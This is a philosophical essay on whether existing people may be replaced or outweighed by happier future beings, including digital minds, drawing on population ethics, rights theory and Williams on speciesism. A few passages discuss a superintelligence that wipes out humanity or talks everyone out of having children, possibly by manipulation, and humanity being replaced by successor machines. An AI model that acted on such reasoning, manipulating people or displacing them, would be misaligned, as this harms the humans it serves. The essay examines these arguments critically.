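Real choices also affect people who will be born later whatever we do, and philosophers disagree about whether to count them. Frick describes three positions. Presentists count only people who are alive now. Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever we choose, as the earlier scoring of Ana's case did and as Singer's "prior existence" view does. Actualists count everyone who ever actually exists, including those who exist because of our choice.

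Suppose a power station can supply either medical equipment that will give Ana 40 good years or a computer on which a digital mind will have 80 good years. Whether the mind's years count depends on how it comes to exist.

| Whose interests count | The mind is already running | It will start next year whatever we do | It will start only if it gets the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | it counts | it doesn't count | it doesn't count |
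| Those who will exist whatever we do | it counts | it counts | it doesn't count |
| All who actually come to exist | it counts | it counts | it counts if we start it |

In the middle case, engineers will start the mind next year even if Ana gets the power, but the mind will then last only a day. A presentist gives Ana the power because only she exists now, while a necessitarian who compares the sizes of the losses gives it to the mind. In the last case, the necessitarian gives Ana the power because the mind will never exist if she gets it.

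The actualist has no settled answer in the last case. If the engineers leave the mind off, only Ana counts, and they have made the right choice for her. If they start it, the mind counts too. If a good life benefits whoever has it, the mind's 80 years then outweigh Ana's 40, and leaving it off would have been wrong. Either choice is right once the engineers have made it, so the view doesn't help them decide.

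Frick gives an example in which, on this view, whichever choice we make is wrong. We must create either a person who will live in agony for 25 years or a different person who will live in agony for 50. If we create the first, we should have created the second, because that would not have been bad for anyone who exists. If we create the second, we should have created the first, for the same reason. Most people would say that we should create the person who will suffer for 25 years.

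All three positions count the claims of a mind that is already running. This weakens Ana's case, because the mind can now lose 80 good years and she can lose only 40. A person who wanted to replace her could start the mind first and bring up the shortage of power afterwards. Presentists and necessitarians can object in advance that starting the mind will be worse for Ana, but once it is running, they have to treat it as they would treat Ben. A person-affecting view therefore protects her from the mind's claims only until the mind exists. She may still have a right not to be killed, but that right is a constraint, which a person-affecting view does not supply.

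### The miserable child

Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to create a miserable child. This is a problem for presentists and necessitarians, who cannot count the child's misery. Most people also believe there is no corresponding reason to create a happy child, and philosophers call these two beliefs together the procreation asymmetry.

Narveson accepted both halves. He argued that we can obey the rule against inflicting misery either by sparing someone misery or by not bringing that person into existence, and that we can break it only if someone exists who suffers. A couple who decide not to have a happy child break no rule, because nobody is less happy than he could have been, but a couple who have a miserable child break the rule against inflicting misery.

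Narveson's last step may not be justified. He argued that a happy child is not happier as a result of being born, because there is no earlier state to compare with. By the same reasoning, a miserable child is not more miserable as a result of being born, so it is hard to see how its parents have inflicted anything on it. Bennett (1978) has a simpler explanation in *On maximizing happiness*. Creating the child would result in real misery for an actual person, which he thinks is wrong in the same way as making a happy person miserable.

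But if we create a happy child, an actual person will be happy. A defender of the view can answer that the miserable child will have a complaint if we create it, while nobody will have a complaint if we don't create the happy one. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* mentions the objection that this answer assumes another asymmetry, between complaints and gratitude. The happy child could be as grateful for its life as the miserable one is bitter, and the defender has to explain why only the bitterness matters.

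One can simply write the difference into the theory. Frick discusses a version, which the philosopher Ben Bradley has described without endorsing, that counts everyone's negative well-being but counts positive well-being only for people who will exist whatever we do. This gives the expected answers about both children. But if a company could start a million digital minds and expected one in a thousand to be miserable, the theory would count the thousand miserable lives against starting them and give no weight to the 999,000 happy ones.

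A couple who want a child face the same problem on a small scale, since any child might turn out to be miserable. They can say that the risk is low and that having a child matters a great deal to them. The company could likewise appeal only to the minds' benefits to existing people, and those benefits would need to be large to justify a thousand miserable lives.

In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer concludes that no defence of the asymmetry succeeds. He thinks we have a lot of reason to settle other planets and create trillions of happy lives, about as much as we would have to prevent trillions of miserable ones. If he is right, the new being's 80 good years are a reason for the swap, though he is not discussing whether to kill anyone to make room.

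### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick thinks presentists, necessitarians and actualists make the same mistake. They disagree with the total view about whose well-being matters, but agree with it about how well-being matters. They assume that if someone's well-being matters, we have a reason to bring it about, just as a collector has a reason to acquire more stamps.

Narveson had already pointed out that a duty to keep our promises does not require us to make as many promises as possible. Frick builds his theory on this comparison. If I promise to walk your dog tomorrow, I have a reason to walk it. If I know I will be away, I have a reason not to promise. But being able to keep the promise gives me no reason to make it. Our reason to keep a promise depends on our having made one to somebody, and Frick holds that our reason to make a person happy likewise depends on that person's existence.

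His argument begins with the claim that people's well-being matters because people matter, not the other way round. A person matters because of her characteristics, such as the capacity to choose her own ends. Someone who never exists has no characteristics, so there is nobody whose missing happiness could matter. Although we have reason to regret that a person lacks happiness, we have no reason to regret that someone who would have been happy never existed.

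To explain why we have a reason not to create a miserable child, Frick proposes that we have a reason to *(if we create a person, make sure that her life is at least worth living)*. The reason applies to everything inside the brackets, so we can comply either by giving the person such a life or by not creating her. If nothing we do could make the child's life worth living, we can comply only by not creating her, so we have a reason not to. Once a person exists, we can comply only by making sure her life is worth living, so we have a reason to help her. On this account, we never have a reason to create someone because she would be happy. Similarly, a climber who has no oxygen mask has a reason to stay off Everest, but owning a mask is not a reason to climb it.

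The non-identity problem remains. In the climate case, presentists and necessitarians must let a small loss to people alive now decide the matter, however much better the lives of people born centuries later would be. One could accept this result, but Frick rejects it and adds a principle for choosing between possible people. If we are going to create someone, we have a reason to create the person whose life will be better. The reason is comparative and does not apply if we create nobody. Frick defends the principle by arguing that we should want the life of anyone who exists to go as well as possible in absolute terms, and that choosing the happier child brings us closer to that.

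Frick's theory gives the new being no claim against Ana, because he is comparing possible new lives and hers is not one of them. The theory protects later human generations much less. Like Savulescu's principle for prospective parents, it favours creating an artificial child over a human one with a worse life, though only for people who are going to create someone anyway. They could avoid this result by having no children, but that would not save humanity either.

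Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise the theory in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones. The post *Against conditional beneficence* objects that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern people. His argument does seem to have a gap, because we can care about people for their own sake and still think it would be good if there were more people to care about, much as parents who love their first child for herself may hope for a second. Frick has shown that someone can consistently decline to add happy people, but not that everyone who cares about people for their own sake must agree with him.

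### Broome's objection to neutrality

Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) quotes this remark in *Should We Value Population?* and says he shares the intuition. He gives the example of a couple who remain childless because they prefer it, and he thinks they do nothing wrong. We think the good life their child would have had gave them no reason to have the child, not even a reason that their own interests outweighed.

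Public policy reflects the same intuition. When a safer road saves people's lives, many of them go on to have children and grandchildren, whose combined well-being will generally be far greater than that of the people saved. Economists leave these descendants out when they put a value on safety. Broome doesn't think crowding explains the omission, because the people we save also use up resources and we save them anyway.

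Even so, he argues that the intuition cannot be true of how good outcomes are. "Neutral" cannot mean "equally good". If adding a being with 20 good years and adding the same being with 80 good years were each exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be equally good. But 80 good years are better for that being than 20 and worse for no one.

So a neutral addition must make the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either, as when we cannot rank two very different careers. Broome calls this neutrality greedy because a neutral addition combined with a real loss can still be neutral overall. Suppose Ana has had 40 good years and will have 80 in all if she lives. We can compare three outcomes.

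- **Ana lives:** she has 80 good years, and the new being never exists.
- **Both exist:** Ana has 80 good years, and the new being has 20.
- **The swap:** Ana has 40 good years, and the new being has 80.

There may be no room for both of them to live, but we can still ask how good that outcome would be. If adding a being with 20 good years is neutral, then both existing is neither better nor worse than only Ana existing. The swap seems better than both existing, since it gives the same two individuals 120 good years instead of 100 and divides them more evenly. Anyone who would give the drug to Ben has already accepted this kind of comparison. If the swap were worse than only Ana existing, then only Ana existing would also be better than both existing, which contradicts the assumption that the addition is neutral. The swap is therefore not worse than letting Ana live, even though she loses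 40 years and the only thing gained is an addition that was supposed to be neutral.

Similar reasoning can also cancel a gain. A treatment that extends Ana's life from 80 years to 85 is an improvement by itself. If it also causes someone to exist who will have only 20 good years, we can no longer call the result better. It is worse than Ana and the newcomer having 80 years each, and on this view, that outcome is no better than Ana living 80 years and the newcomer never existing.

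Broome's example is global warming, which he expected to kill tens of millions of people over time. It will also change how many people are ever born, probably by more than the number it kills. We ignore this change because we think it is neutral, but if neutral changes can cancel losses, we cannot be confident that these deaths make the world worse.

A necessitarian can reply that the swap is plainly worse, because Ana is the only one who exists whether or not we make it. But when we compare the swap with the outcome in which both exist, the new being exists either way and has to count. The necessitarian's ranking is therefore circular: Ana's living alone is better than the swap, the swap is better than both existing, and both existing is as good as Ana's living alone. A necessitarian can avoid this by saying that how two outcomes compare depends on what else we could choose. Frick defends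 a similar view in discussing a related puzzle. In Ana's case, where there is room for only one, this could mean that the outcome in which both exist is irrelevant to judging the swap.

Broome also allows that the intuition may be defensible as a claim about what we ought to do, even though it fails as a claim about which outcomes are better. Ana's supporters can then say that we have no reason to create the new being and a strong reason not to take her life, without ranking the outcomes. But they can no longer say that the swap is wrong simply because it makes the world worse.

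### A willing end to childbearing

Whatever its difficulties, this view gives a clear reason against killing people to make room for better-off successors. It gives much less reason to object if people stop having children.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies T. M. Scanlon's moral theory to causing human extinction. On this theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Only people who exist at some time can reject a principle. She concludes that neither the millions who would never be born nor the loss of civilisation in itself gives us a reason to prevent extinction. Living people could object to pain, an early death, or the distress of knowing that humanity was about to end. She thinks causing extinction would not be wrong if nobody suffered any of these against their will.

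Torres makes a similar point by separating the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, which Torres holds with some qualifications, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct is bad. On this view, if a superintelligence killed everyone with drones and engineered diseases, that would be the worst catastrophe possible, because it would have the most victims. If it instead persuaded everyone by good arguments to have no children, and the last people died of old age some 120 years later, nothing about the extinction would be bad. It may still be unclear how willing that choice was, because people would find it hard to tell whether a system far cleverer than they are had convinced or manipulated them.

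Even voluntary extinction could be hard on the last people. They would grow old with nobody younger to look after them, and many would find little point in what they were doing. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it is always a harm to come into existence, allows that it might be right to create some new people to make the final generations less miserable. Successor machines that nursed the last humans and carried on some of their work would leave them with fewer complaints than if they had died out alone. On a person-affecting view, then, gently replacing humanity may be easier to justify than letting it die out with no successor.

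Utilitarians who hold the total view find this shocking. Henry Sidgwick wrote in the nineteenth century that, for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. Many non-utilitarians also feel that something would have gone badly wrong. Frick describes the philosopher Jonathan Glover's example, in which everyone takes a drug that makes them infertile but so happy that they don't mind being the last generation. No one has a complaint, yet Glover thinks it would be wrong to take the drug.

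The philosopher James Lenman argues that humanity will die out eventually and that there is no impersonal reason to prefer that it happen later. We do not think the world must contain as many white rhinos as possible at any one time, so he asks why it should matter how many there are over the whole of history. Frick agrees that the happiness of future people is no reason to keep humanity going. But he thinks Lenman's conclusion is so hard to believe that it would count against the asymmetry, and he avoids it by appealing to a value that humanity has for its own sake.

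## The view that persons may not be traded for a greater total

Once the new being exists, a person-affecting view no longer protects Ana from its claims, because the being can lose more years than she can. Many philosophers think killing her would still be wrong. They object to weighing her losses against someone else's gains as if both belonged to one life.

### Why a gain to one person does not repay another

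An unpleasant hour at the dentist is worthwhile because the same person who sits through it avoids months of toothache. Utilitarians reason about a whole society in much the same way, accepting losses in some lives for larger gains in others. Rawls thought this treats a society as if it were one person. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, quote his complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

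In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that there is no "social entity" that could give something up for its own later good. There are only individual people, each with one life, and when we use one of them to benefit others, that person gets nothing back.

Nozick concluded that rights work as side constraints. A goal is something to achieve as fully as possible, so a person whose goal was to minimise killing would kill once to prevent two killings. A side constraint limits what we may do in pursuit of any goal, including minimising killing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought people have these rights before there are any laws or contracts. According to Essential Scholars (2022), he also held that if Smith may not violate Jones's rights, neither may a large group that includes Smith. So Ana's neighbours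 could not gain a right to replace her by voting for it.

Chappell, who is a utilitarian, and Meissner reply that the people who would benefit from a sacrifice are separate individuals too, each living the only life they have. They quote de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who point out that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor accepts that we may sometimes make one person worse off to benefit another. So imposing a loss on Ana cannot be wrong merely because she gets nothing in return.

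This is a good reply on behalf of people in need, but the new being is not in need. A tax also leaves the taxpayer with most of what makes her life worth living, while the swap takes all 40 of Ana's years. To rule out the swap without ruling out taxes, we need to know what is special about killing.

### Kamm on inviolability

Side constraints lead to a puzzle that Nozick himself noticed. Suppose a murderer has sent a trolley towards five people, and you can stop it only by pushing a bystander in front of it. A side constraint forbids you to push him. But if murder is so terrible, it seems odd that you may not commit one to prevent five. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, after the family of theories that limit what we may do even to bring about the best results.

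A common explanation of why you may not kill a bystander to stop someone else from killing five people is that you would be doing the killing yourself. In Alex Voorhoeve's interview *Frances Kamm* (2009), Kamm, a philosopher, explains why this did not satisfy her. Suppose you have planted a bomb that will kill five people, and you can now stop it only by killing a sixth. You will be a killer either way, and killing the sixth person would leave you with fewer victims, but it still seems wrong to kill him.

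Kamm therefore looks at the victims rather than the killer. She thinks one measure of people's worth is what others are permitted to do to them. If it were permissible to kill one person to save five, then everyone would be someone whom others may kill for that purpose. If it is not permissible, the five might be murdered, which would wrong them, but they would still be people whom nobody is permitted to treat in this way. Kamm calls this status inviolability. We cannot produce more of it by killing someone, because people have it by nature, whether or not others respect it.

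The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that our status might equally depend on how much others may do to save us. If nobody may kill one person to save five, each of us is more inviolable but less "saveable". Kamm answers that we can learn nothing about the worth of each person from the number of people in a group. You might give up a valuable jug to save a large collection of knick-knacks, but that would not show that any single knick-knack was precious. Voorhoeve replies that it would show something, since how many knick-knacks it takes for you to give up the jug depends on what each is worth. He seems right about the knick-knacks, and Kamm needs a better argument for treating people differently.

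Kagan's objection matters less for Ana. A ban on killing one person to save five means that the five will die, whereas nobody dies because of a ban on killing one person to create five. So even someone who thinks being saveable is just as important as being inviolable could accept the second ban.

A larger gap in Kamm's account is that she does not know what gives us this status, though she suspects it has something to do with our being rational. She also says that we cannot give ourselves a status by deciding to have it. Her argument therefore explains what a constraint on killing would express, but relies on our judgments about particular cases to show that the constraint exists. She admits that these judgments could be mistaken even if everyone shares them, just as nearly everyone makes the same mistakes about probability.

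### Whether each person's good can matter separately and still count in a sum

Some people who say that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons are objecting to an attitude. Chappell illustrates it with Connie, who has only enough antidote for one of two poison victims. Because the total will be the same whichever she saves, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a 20-dollar bill and two tens. She is wrong to think of people as she would of money, which is fungible, meaning that any 20 dollars will do as well as any other.

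Chappell argues that a utilitarian doesn't have to treat people as interchangeable. Connie has a single desire, for as much well-being as possible, and the two victims are just two ways of satisfying it. A better utilitarian would have a separate desire for each person's good, so she would want to save both victims and find it painful to choose between them. She would still save two people rather than one, but she would go on regretting the one's death for that person's sake. Similarly, someone who loved every painting in her collection might smother a fire with one to save five others, and would still miss the one she lost.

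He also suggests that death may be bad partly because it cuts short a person's plans and projects, not only because it prevents future happiness. This would make it harder to justify replacing Ana with a slightly happier being. If her broken plans counted as much as 50 good years, her death would be a loss of 90 in all, more than the 80 the new being would have. But two new beings would have 160 good years between them, which would exceed that loss.

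People who might never exist are a problem for Chappell's account, because we cannot want them to live for their own sake. He suggests that we can still want each possible life separately, perhaps "for the sake of the world". He leaves open whether we should therefore favour people who already exist.

Chappell has shown that a utilitarian can care about Ana in particular and not just about the total. But that does not make it wrong to replace her, and he acknowledges that critics may still think utilitarians are mistaken about which acts are right. A person who killed Ana after much anguish would have a better character than Connie, but the outcome for Ana would be the same.

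### McMahan's answer

McMahan, who thinks utilitarians cannot avoid replaceability, combines three ideas of his own. The first is that the strength of an individual's interest in continuing to live depends on how much good lies ahead and on how closely the individual's mind now is connected to the mind that will enjoy that good. Ana remembers her past and has plans she expects to carry out, so her ties to her future self are strong. A late fetus may have 80 good years ahead but has almost nothing in its mind that will last, so its present interest in those years is weak.

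McMahan holds that a being with only weak ties to its future still has some stake in it. He uses an example from Bernard Williams, in which you learn that someone will erase all your memories, beliefs and character over the next hour, leaving you conscious, and will then torture you. You would have good reason to fear the torture, so having the same continuing consciousness is enough to give you some stake in what happens. McMahan infers that killing a conscious fetus or a newborn frustrates an interest, but a very weak one. He thinks it can be right to replace a fetus that has an incurable condition and would have a short, poor life with one that would live well, and he accepts that the same holds for a premature infant at the same stage of development. Many readers will reject that conclusion, but they can still agree with him about Ana.

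His second idea is that a reason based on someone's interest is stronger than the impersonal reason to produce an equal benefit by creating somebody. Suppose it is ten times as strong. Ana's 40 good years then count as 400 units, while a new being's 80 years count as only 80, so it would be wrong to swap her for one or even two new beings.

McMahan sees that this is not enough. Five new beings would have 400 units between them, equal to Ana's weighted interest, and six would have 480. As with Singer's thwarted desires, a larger multiplier would only raise the number of new beings needed. An infinite multiplier would protect her, but it would have strange results in other cases. McMahan suggests that the reason not to create a miserable child may also be impersonal. If it is, an infinite multiplier would make a couple's mild wish for a child outweigh any amount of misery in the child's life.

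This is why he adds a third idea, a constraint against killing people who have not made themselves liable to be killed, for instance by attacking someone. The constraint applies to the act of killing Ana and adds no units to her side, so someone who wants to replace her cannot get around it simply by proposing seven beings instead of six.

McMahan nevertheless thinks that enough could be at stake to override any constraint, so replacing a person might be permissible "in extreme conditions". An absolute ban is hard to accept, because it would forbid killing one innocent person even if a whole city would otherwise die. He thinks it may be enough that replacing a person is never permissible in practice.

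### What may count towards an exception

Whether the constraint is sufficient depends on how high the threshold is and what can count towards it. McMahan gives no figure. Suppose the constraint no longer applies when the new beings' good exceeds Ana's weighted interest by more than a million units. Justifying killing her would then require 12,506 new beings with 80 good years each. That may sound reassuring, since it is hard to think of a real situation in which killing one person is the only way to create thousands of others.

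But the question about successors concerns everyone alive. If each of 8.3 billion people has the same protection as Ana, it would take about 100 trillion new beings to justify killing them all. Settling the stars a few seconds sooner would produce that many, by the smaller of Bostrom's estimates. A finite threshold therefore offers little protection if every possible happy life counts towards it.

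A defender of the constraint could say that only the prevention of terrible losses can justify an exception. Most people who would kill one person to save a city would not kill one to found a new city of happy strangers. Kamm describes a view of Judith Jarvis Thomson's that gives this restriction some theoretical support. On that view, before we infringe one person's right in order to help others, we have to compare that person's loss with what each of the others would suffer if we didn't, one at a time. If Ana lives, the beings who might have replaced her suffer nothing, so there is no loss to compare with hers. On this version of the constraint, creating any number of new beings could never justify killing her.

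McMahan does not make this distinction, and it would not protect Ana from being sacrificed for beings that already exist. Suppose the engineers start a million digital minds and can then keep them running only by shutting off Ana's life support. Each mind can then lose as much as she can. On Thomson's view, killing Ana may still be unjustified, because no single mind would lose far more than she would. But if the number of people at risk can justify an exception when a city is in danger, the number of minds could justify one here.

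### Whether numbers count when nobody is killed

A doctor who gives a scarce drug to five patients instead of one kills nobody, but some philosophers still deny that the doctor should favor the larger group. *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (2006) describes John Taurek's version of the case, in which the one patient is named David. Taurek thought it fair to toss a coin, giving everyone an equal chance of survival. Sanders explains that Taurek would do the same with one person on one side and ten billion on the other.

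His reason was that five deaths are not a bigger loss to anyone. David would lose his life, each of the others would lose theirs, and nobody would lose five lives. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) allows that this may be true but argues that Taurek overlooks another way five deaths could be worse. If one person's loss counts, it is hard to see why the same loss to four more people should count for nothing. Kamm also thinks we should protect five people's rights rather than one other person's when both are under threat and we can protect either without mistreating anyone.

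T. M. Scanlon's best-known case makes adding up different people's claims look much worse. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and the staff can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match. It seems that they should interrupt it, however many people are watching. Scanlon explains that we should compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's complaint separately, and no viewer has one nearly as strong.

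Parfit objected that small benefits must be able to add up. Chappell and Meissner describe his example of a community of just over a million people. Suppose we think it better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of others an extra minute. If we make this choice once for each member, everyone gains a year. If we had instead given everyone else the minute each time, each person would have gained more than a million minutes, or about two years. One could reply that we should judge the series as a single policy, in which each person has two years at stake. Parfit thought that a principle that has to change when we apply it repeatedly is only a rule of thumb.

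Many philosophers look for a middle position. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) starts from two common judgments, that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, and that we should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. He proposes that we count a claim as relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and then satisfy the group whose relevant claims have the greater total strength.

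In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve explains which claims are relevant by considering how much people may favour themselves. You are not obliged to give up your life, or perhaps even the use of your legs, to save a stranger's life, but you would be wrong to let the stranger die to avoid a sore throat. He argues that we should count a claim only if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing one. We can sympathise with someone who fears being bedridden for life, but not with someone who would let another person die to be rid of a sore throat.

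Voorhoeve's rule is about claims, and it doesn't determine whether beings who might never exist have any. In a doctoral thesis, Mann (2026) applies the idea of relevance to choices about who will exist and uses it to limit how far we may add up possible people's well-being. Such a limit could keep many tiny benefits from outweighing Ana's claim. A million digital minds that each lived for one happy hour would have about 114 good years between them. The total view ranks them above Ana's 40 years, but an hour seems too little to count against 40 years of someone's life. If the new beings would each have 80 good years, however, their stake is at least as large as hers. Anyone who gives possible beings claims of that size has to let those claims add up, and Voorhoeve's rule then offers Ana little protection.

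### Curran on tiny chances of saving many people

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) uses limits on aggregation to argue against longtermists, who think we should devote much of our effort to improving the far future because so many people may live then. She sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that future people have claims to our help just as living people do. Even then, she argues, we would usually still have to help the living.

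In her main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can pay either for an operation that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for research into AI safety. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. This would reduce the expected number of deaths from 100 to 50, saving five times as many lives on average as the operation.

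Without Arthur's help, each of the ten patients will die, while each of the 100 million would only face a risk of death that is higher by one in two million. For a person with 40 good years left, removing that extra risk is worth about ten minutes of life. Curran thinks that a claim to so small a benefit is too weak to be relevant. If you saw a child choking across a road, you would have to help, even at a tiny risk of being hit by a car. You could not justifiably put avoiding that risk ahead of the child's life, so by Voorhoeve's test, such a tiny risk should not count against the patients' lives either.

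An objector might say that Arthur should consider the deaths he would prevent, not each person's chances. Curran would agree that these deaths matter if each person's risk were independent of everyone else's, since about 50 more people would then die if Arthur chose the patients. But a catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody. Arthur can be almost sure that the research will not save a single life, so he cannot justify letting the ten patients die by pointing to 50 people who would have died in their place.

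Curran admits that this way of thinking has a serious drawback. It also seems to count against preparing for natural disasters, which nearly everyone supports. She finds it hard to give up the belief that we should save one person from death rather than spare many people a small inconvenience, and equally hard to accept that we may not guard against catastrophes. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently let us both put the one person first and guard against catastrophes.

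Her argument concerns uncertain benefits, so it protects living people much better against promises about distant galaxies than against plans that are likely to work. She allows that some acts, such as leaving money in trust, may have predictable effects on the future. If a company were nearly certain that it could start a thousand digital minds tomorrow, her argument from uncertainty would not weaken their claims. We would have to ask whether beings who will exist only if we create them have claims at all, a question she deliberately leaves aside.

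Some future people will exist whatever we do, and it is hard to deny that they have claims to life. A constraint on killing protects them as well as Ana. If someone buries a bomb today and it goes off in a hundred years, they will have killed its victims, even though those people had not been born when it was buried. Likewise, someone who knowingly built successors that would later kill our great-grandchildren could not defend this by saying that the victims did not exist at the time. But the constraint also forbids us to kill Ana for the benefit of those great-grandchildren, even if they would gain more than she would lose.

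### Killing, letting die and imposing a risk

Constraints are strongest against killing, but some ways of killing are harder to justify than others. Most people who would not push a bystander in front of a trolley to save five would divert it onto a side track where it would kill one person. Kamm explains this by proposing that we may cause harm as a side effect of a greater good, but not as a side effect of the mere means to it. When we divert the trolley, the greater good is the five's escape, and the one dies because the trolley is now moving away from them. When we push the bystander, we harm him in order to save the five.

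This distinction does not by itself justify replacing Ana by starting the new being on the power supply that keeps her alive, even if her death could then be described as a side effect rather than a way to make room. Kamm's principle allows such harm only when it is necessary to save a greater number of people, and starting the new being does not save anyone. Her principle would permit the plan only if we treated creating people as equivalent to saving them.

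If Ana is ill and others merely decline to treat her, a constraint against killing does not apply, so we have to decide the case using only McMahan's remaining ideas. If treating her would use the resources needed to create six new beings, creating them again outweighs treating her, by 480 units to 400. Anyone who accepts these figures has to let her die. To avoid this, we could give her interest more weight, deny that there is any reason to create happy beings, or hold that people have a right to some medical care whatever else we could do with the money.

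Even so, Kamm does not think we should always give scarce treatment to whoever would do the most good with it. If a single organ could save either a janitor or a doctor who would then save five other people, she would not give the doctor priority. By the same reasoning, Ana's claim to a treatment would be no weaker than a brilliant scientist's. But Kamm makes an exception when one patient could help distribute the resource itself, for example by carrying the remaining organs across a river to people who need them.

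Constraints are weakest when they apply to very small risks. Curran imagines a new flight path that would shorten many people's journeys but create a tiny risk that a plane would fall and kill the only inhabitant of a remote island. Most of us would allow the flights, although we would not let anyone kill the islander to save the passengers an hour. If Ana lived there and the risk were one in ten million, she would lose about two minutes of life on average.

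Whether the same argument permits building powerful AI, which also exposes people to a risk, depends on how large the risk is. The low end of Musk's estimate of the extinction risk from AI is 10 percent. If Ana faced that chance of dying now, she would lose four good years on average, and the risk would be a million times greater than the one from the flights. Nobody would open a flight path that had a one-in-ten chance of killing the person underneath it, however many passengers it benefited.

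## The view that we may side with existing human beings

The reasons given so far for not killing Ana would protect a Martian equally. A person-affecting view counts anyone who already exists, and a constraint on killing covers persons of every species. Many people also feel that humans may stand up for other humans simply because they are human. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this feeling in a late lecture, "The Human Prejudice". In his own description of the lecture, quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he says that philosophers who call this outlook a prejudice like racism are making a deep mistake that involves projecting human attitudes onto the universe.

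### Importance to us

Traditional humanists thought that human beings mattered most in the scheme of things, for instance because God had chosen to take human form. Williams denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which one thing matters more than another. But humans can be important to humans, and Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams thought this was enough. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking what they are like.

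Williams objected to the claim that humans matter because they have language and culture. He replied that insects can do amazing things too, and that our abilities are no more important than theirs from a cosmic point of view. Some philosophers, including Singer and Savulescu, think that being a person is what counts, and that this requires capacities such as rationality and self-awareness. Williams called this view personism and asked why those capacities should count. If they count because they matter to us, then being human matters to us too. If they count because a world containing them is simply better, he thought the argument again relied on the cosmic point of view.

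This argument may show only that personists have no firmer foundation than humanists, not that the humanists are right, which is probably less than Williams wanted. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the lecture, points out that people who deny that humans matter more are also speaking from a human point of view, so they don't need a cosmic one. It also points out that we can value culture in other animals, so valuing culture isn't just another way of favouring ourselves.

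He also attacked the idea of an ideal observer, which philosophers use to explain what caring about everyone impartially would mean. He thought that anyone who took on all the suffering in the world would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu answered that the observer would share everyone's happiness too. Grau doubts that happiness would much console someone in such torment. But even if no observer could stay sane while feeling everything at once, that would tell us little about whether the separate lives are worth living.

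### The benevolent aliens

Williams imagined aliens who are wiser and better than we are. After careful thought, they conclude that the world would be improved if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or if they removed us. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) reports that Williams thought the only question left at that point was "Which side are you on?"

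He compared us to an ethnic or cultural group defending its identity against outsiders who want to absorb it. He thought loyalty to one's species was an ethical idea that we already use whenever we give people special consideration for being human. He knew that appeals to group loyalty have often come with lies and violence. But he suspected that personists would end up collaborating with the aliens, because they would have to regard their own reluctance as another self-serving prejudice.

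Singer thought that if a fair-minded and well-informed judge found that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should side with what is right and not with our tribe. That condition makes his answer easier to accept, because the case then resembles killing one person to save a city. Aliens who merely expected to be happier on our land than we are wouldn't meet the condition, but Singer's utilitarianism would still support replacing us with them if they would be happy enough. His theory is therefore less moderate than his answer suggests.

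Savulescu thought that self-interest could make it rational to resist, even if morality required us to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether a personist could justify resistance morally. Self-interest also justifies too little. If the aliens came only for Ana, she would have a self-interested reason to fight them, but a neighbour who was in no danger would have no such reason to help her, even though most of us would admire a neighbour who did.

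Williams seems to have overlooked personists who are not utilitarians. Someone who believes that every person has a right not to be killed can object that the aliens are about to murder more than eight billion people, and would object in the same way if we were planning to exterminate the aliens. This objection doesn't require loyalty to humanity. Such loyalty matters more when nobody dies early, for example if the aliens persuade us to stop having children, or if people have to choose between raising human children and building artificial ones.

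Anyone can appeal to loyalty, though. The aliens could say they were siding with their own kind, and an engineer who felt closer to his machines than to his neighbours could say he was siding with the machines. If our loyalty needs no justification, it is hard to see why theirs would. Williams might have accepted this, since he was explaining what we could say to ourselves, not what would convince the aliens. But then loyalty can help us decide whom to support in a fight, but not find terms that both sides could accept.

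### Whether the comparison with racism holds

In his abstract for *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer says that we often discount the interests of sentient beings merely because they are not human, and that this bias resembles racism and sexism in important ways. Williams saw a difference in how people defend these attitudes. Racists who try to give reasons usually invent some, such as a supposed lack of intelligence. People who favour humans openly say so, and they seem to accept "it's a human being" as a sufficient reason.

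Savulescu replied that this difference is accidental, because a racist could also say "he's white" and give no further reason. Grau answered that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that an accidental fact about us can still be fundamental. That is a fair reading of Williams. But a racist who offered no excuses would be no better than one who offered bad ones, and Williams admitted that favouring humans might still be a prejudice despite the difference.

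A better defence starts from family ties. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) describes a case in which you can save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or your brother drowning on the other. Many people think you may save your brother. But no one should accept shared race as an excuse for saving one person instead of two. To defend partiality towards humanity, we have to explain why sharing a species is more like sharing a family than like sharing a race.

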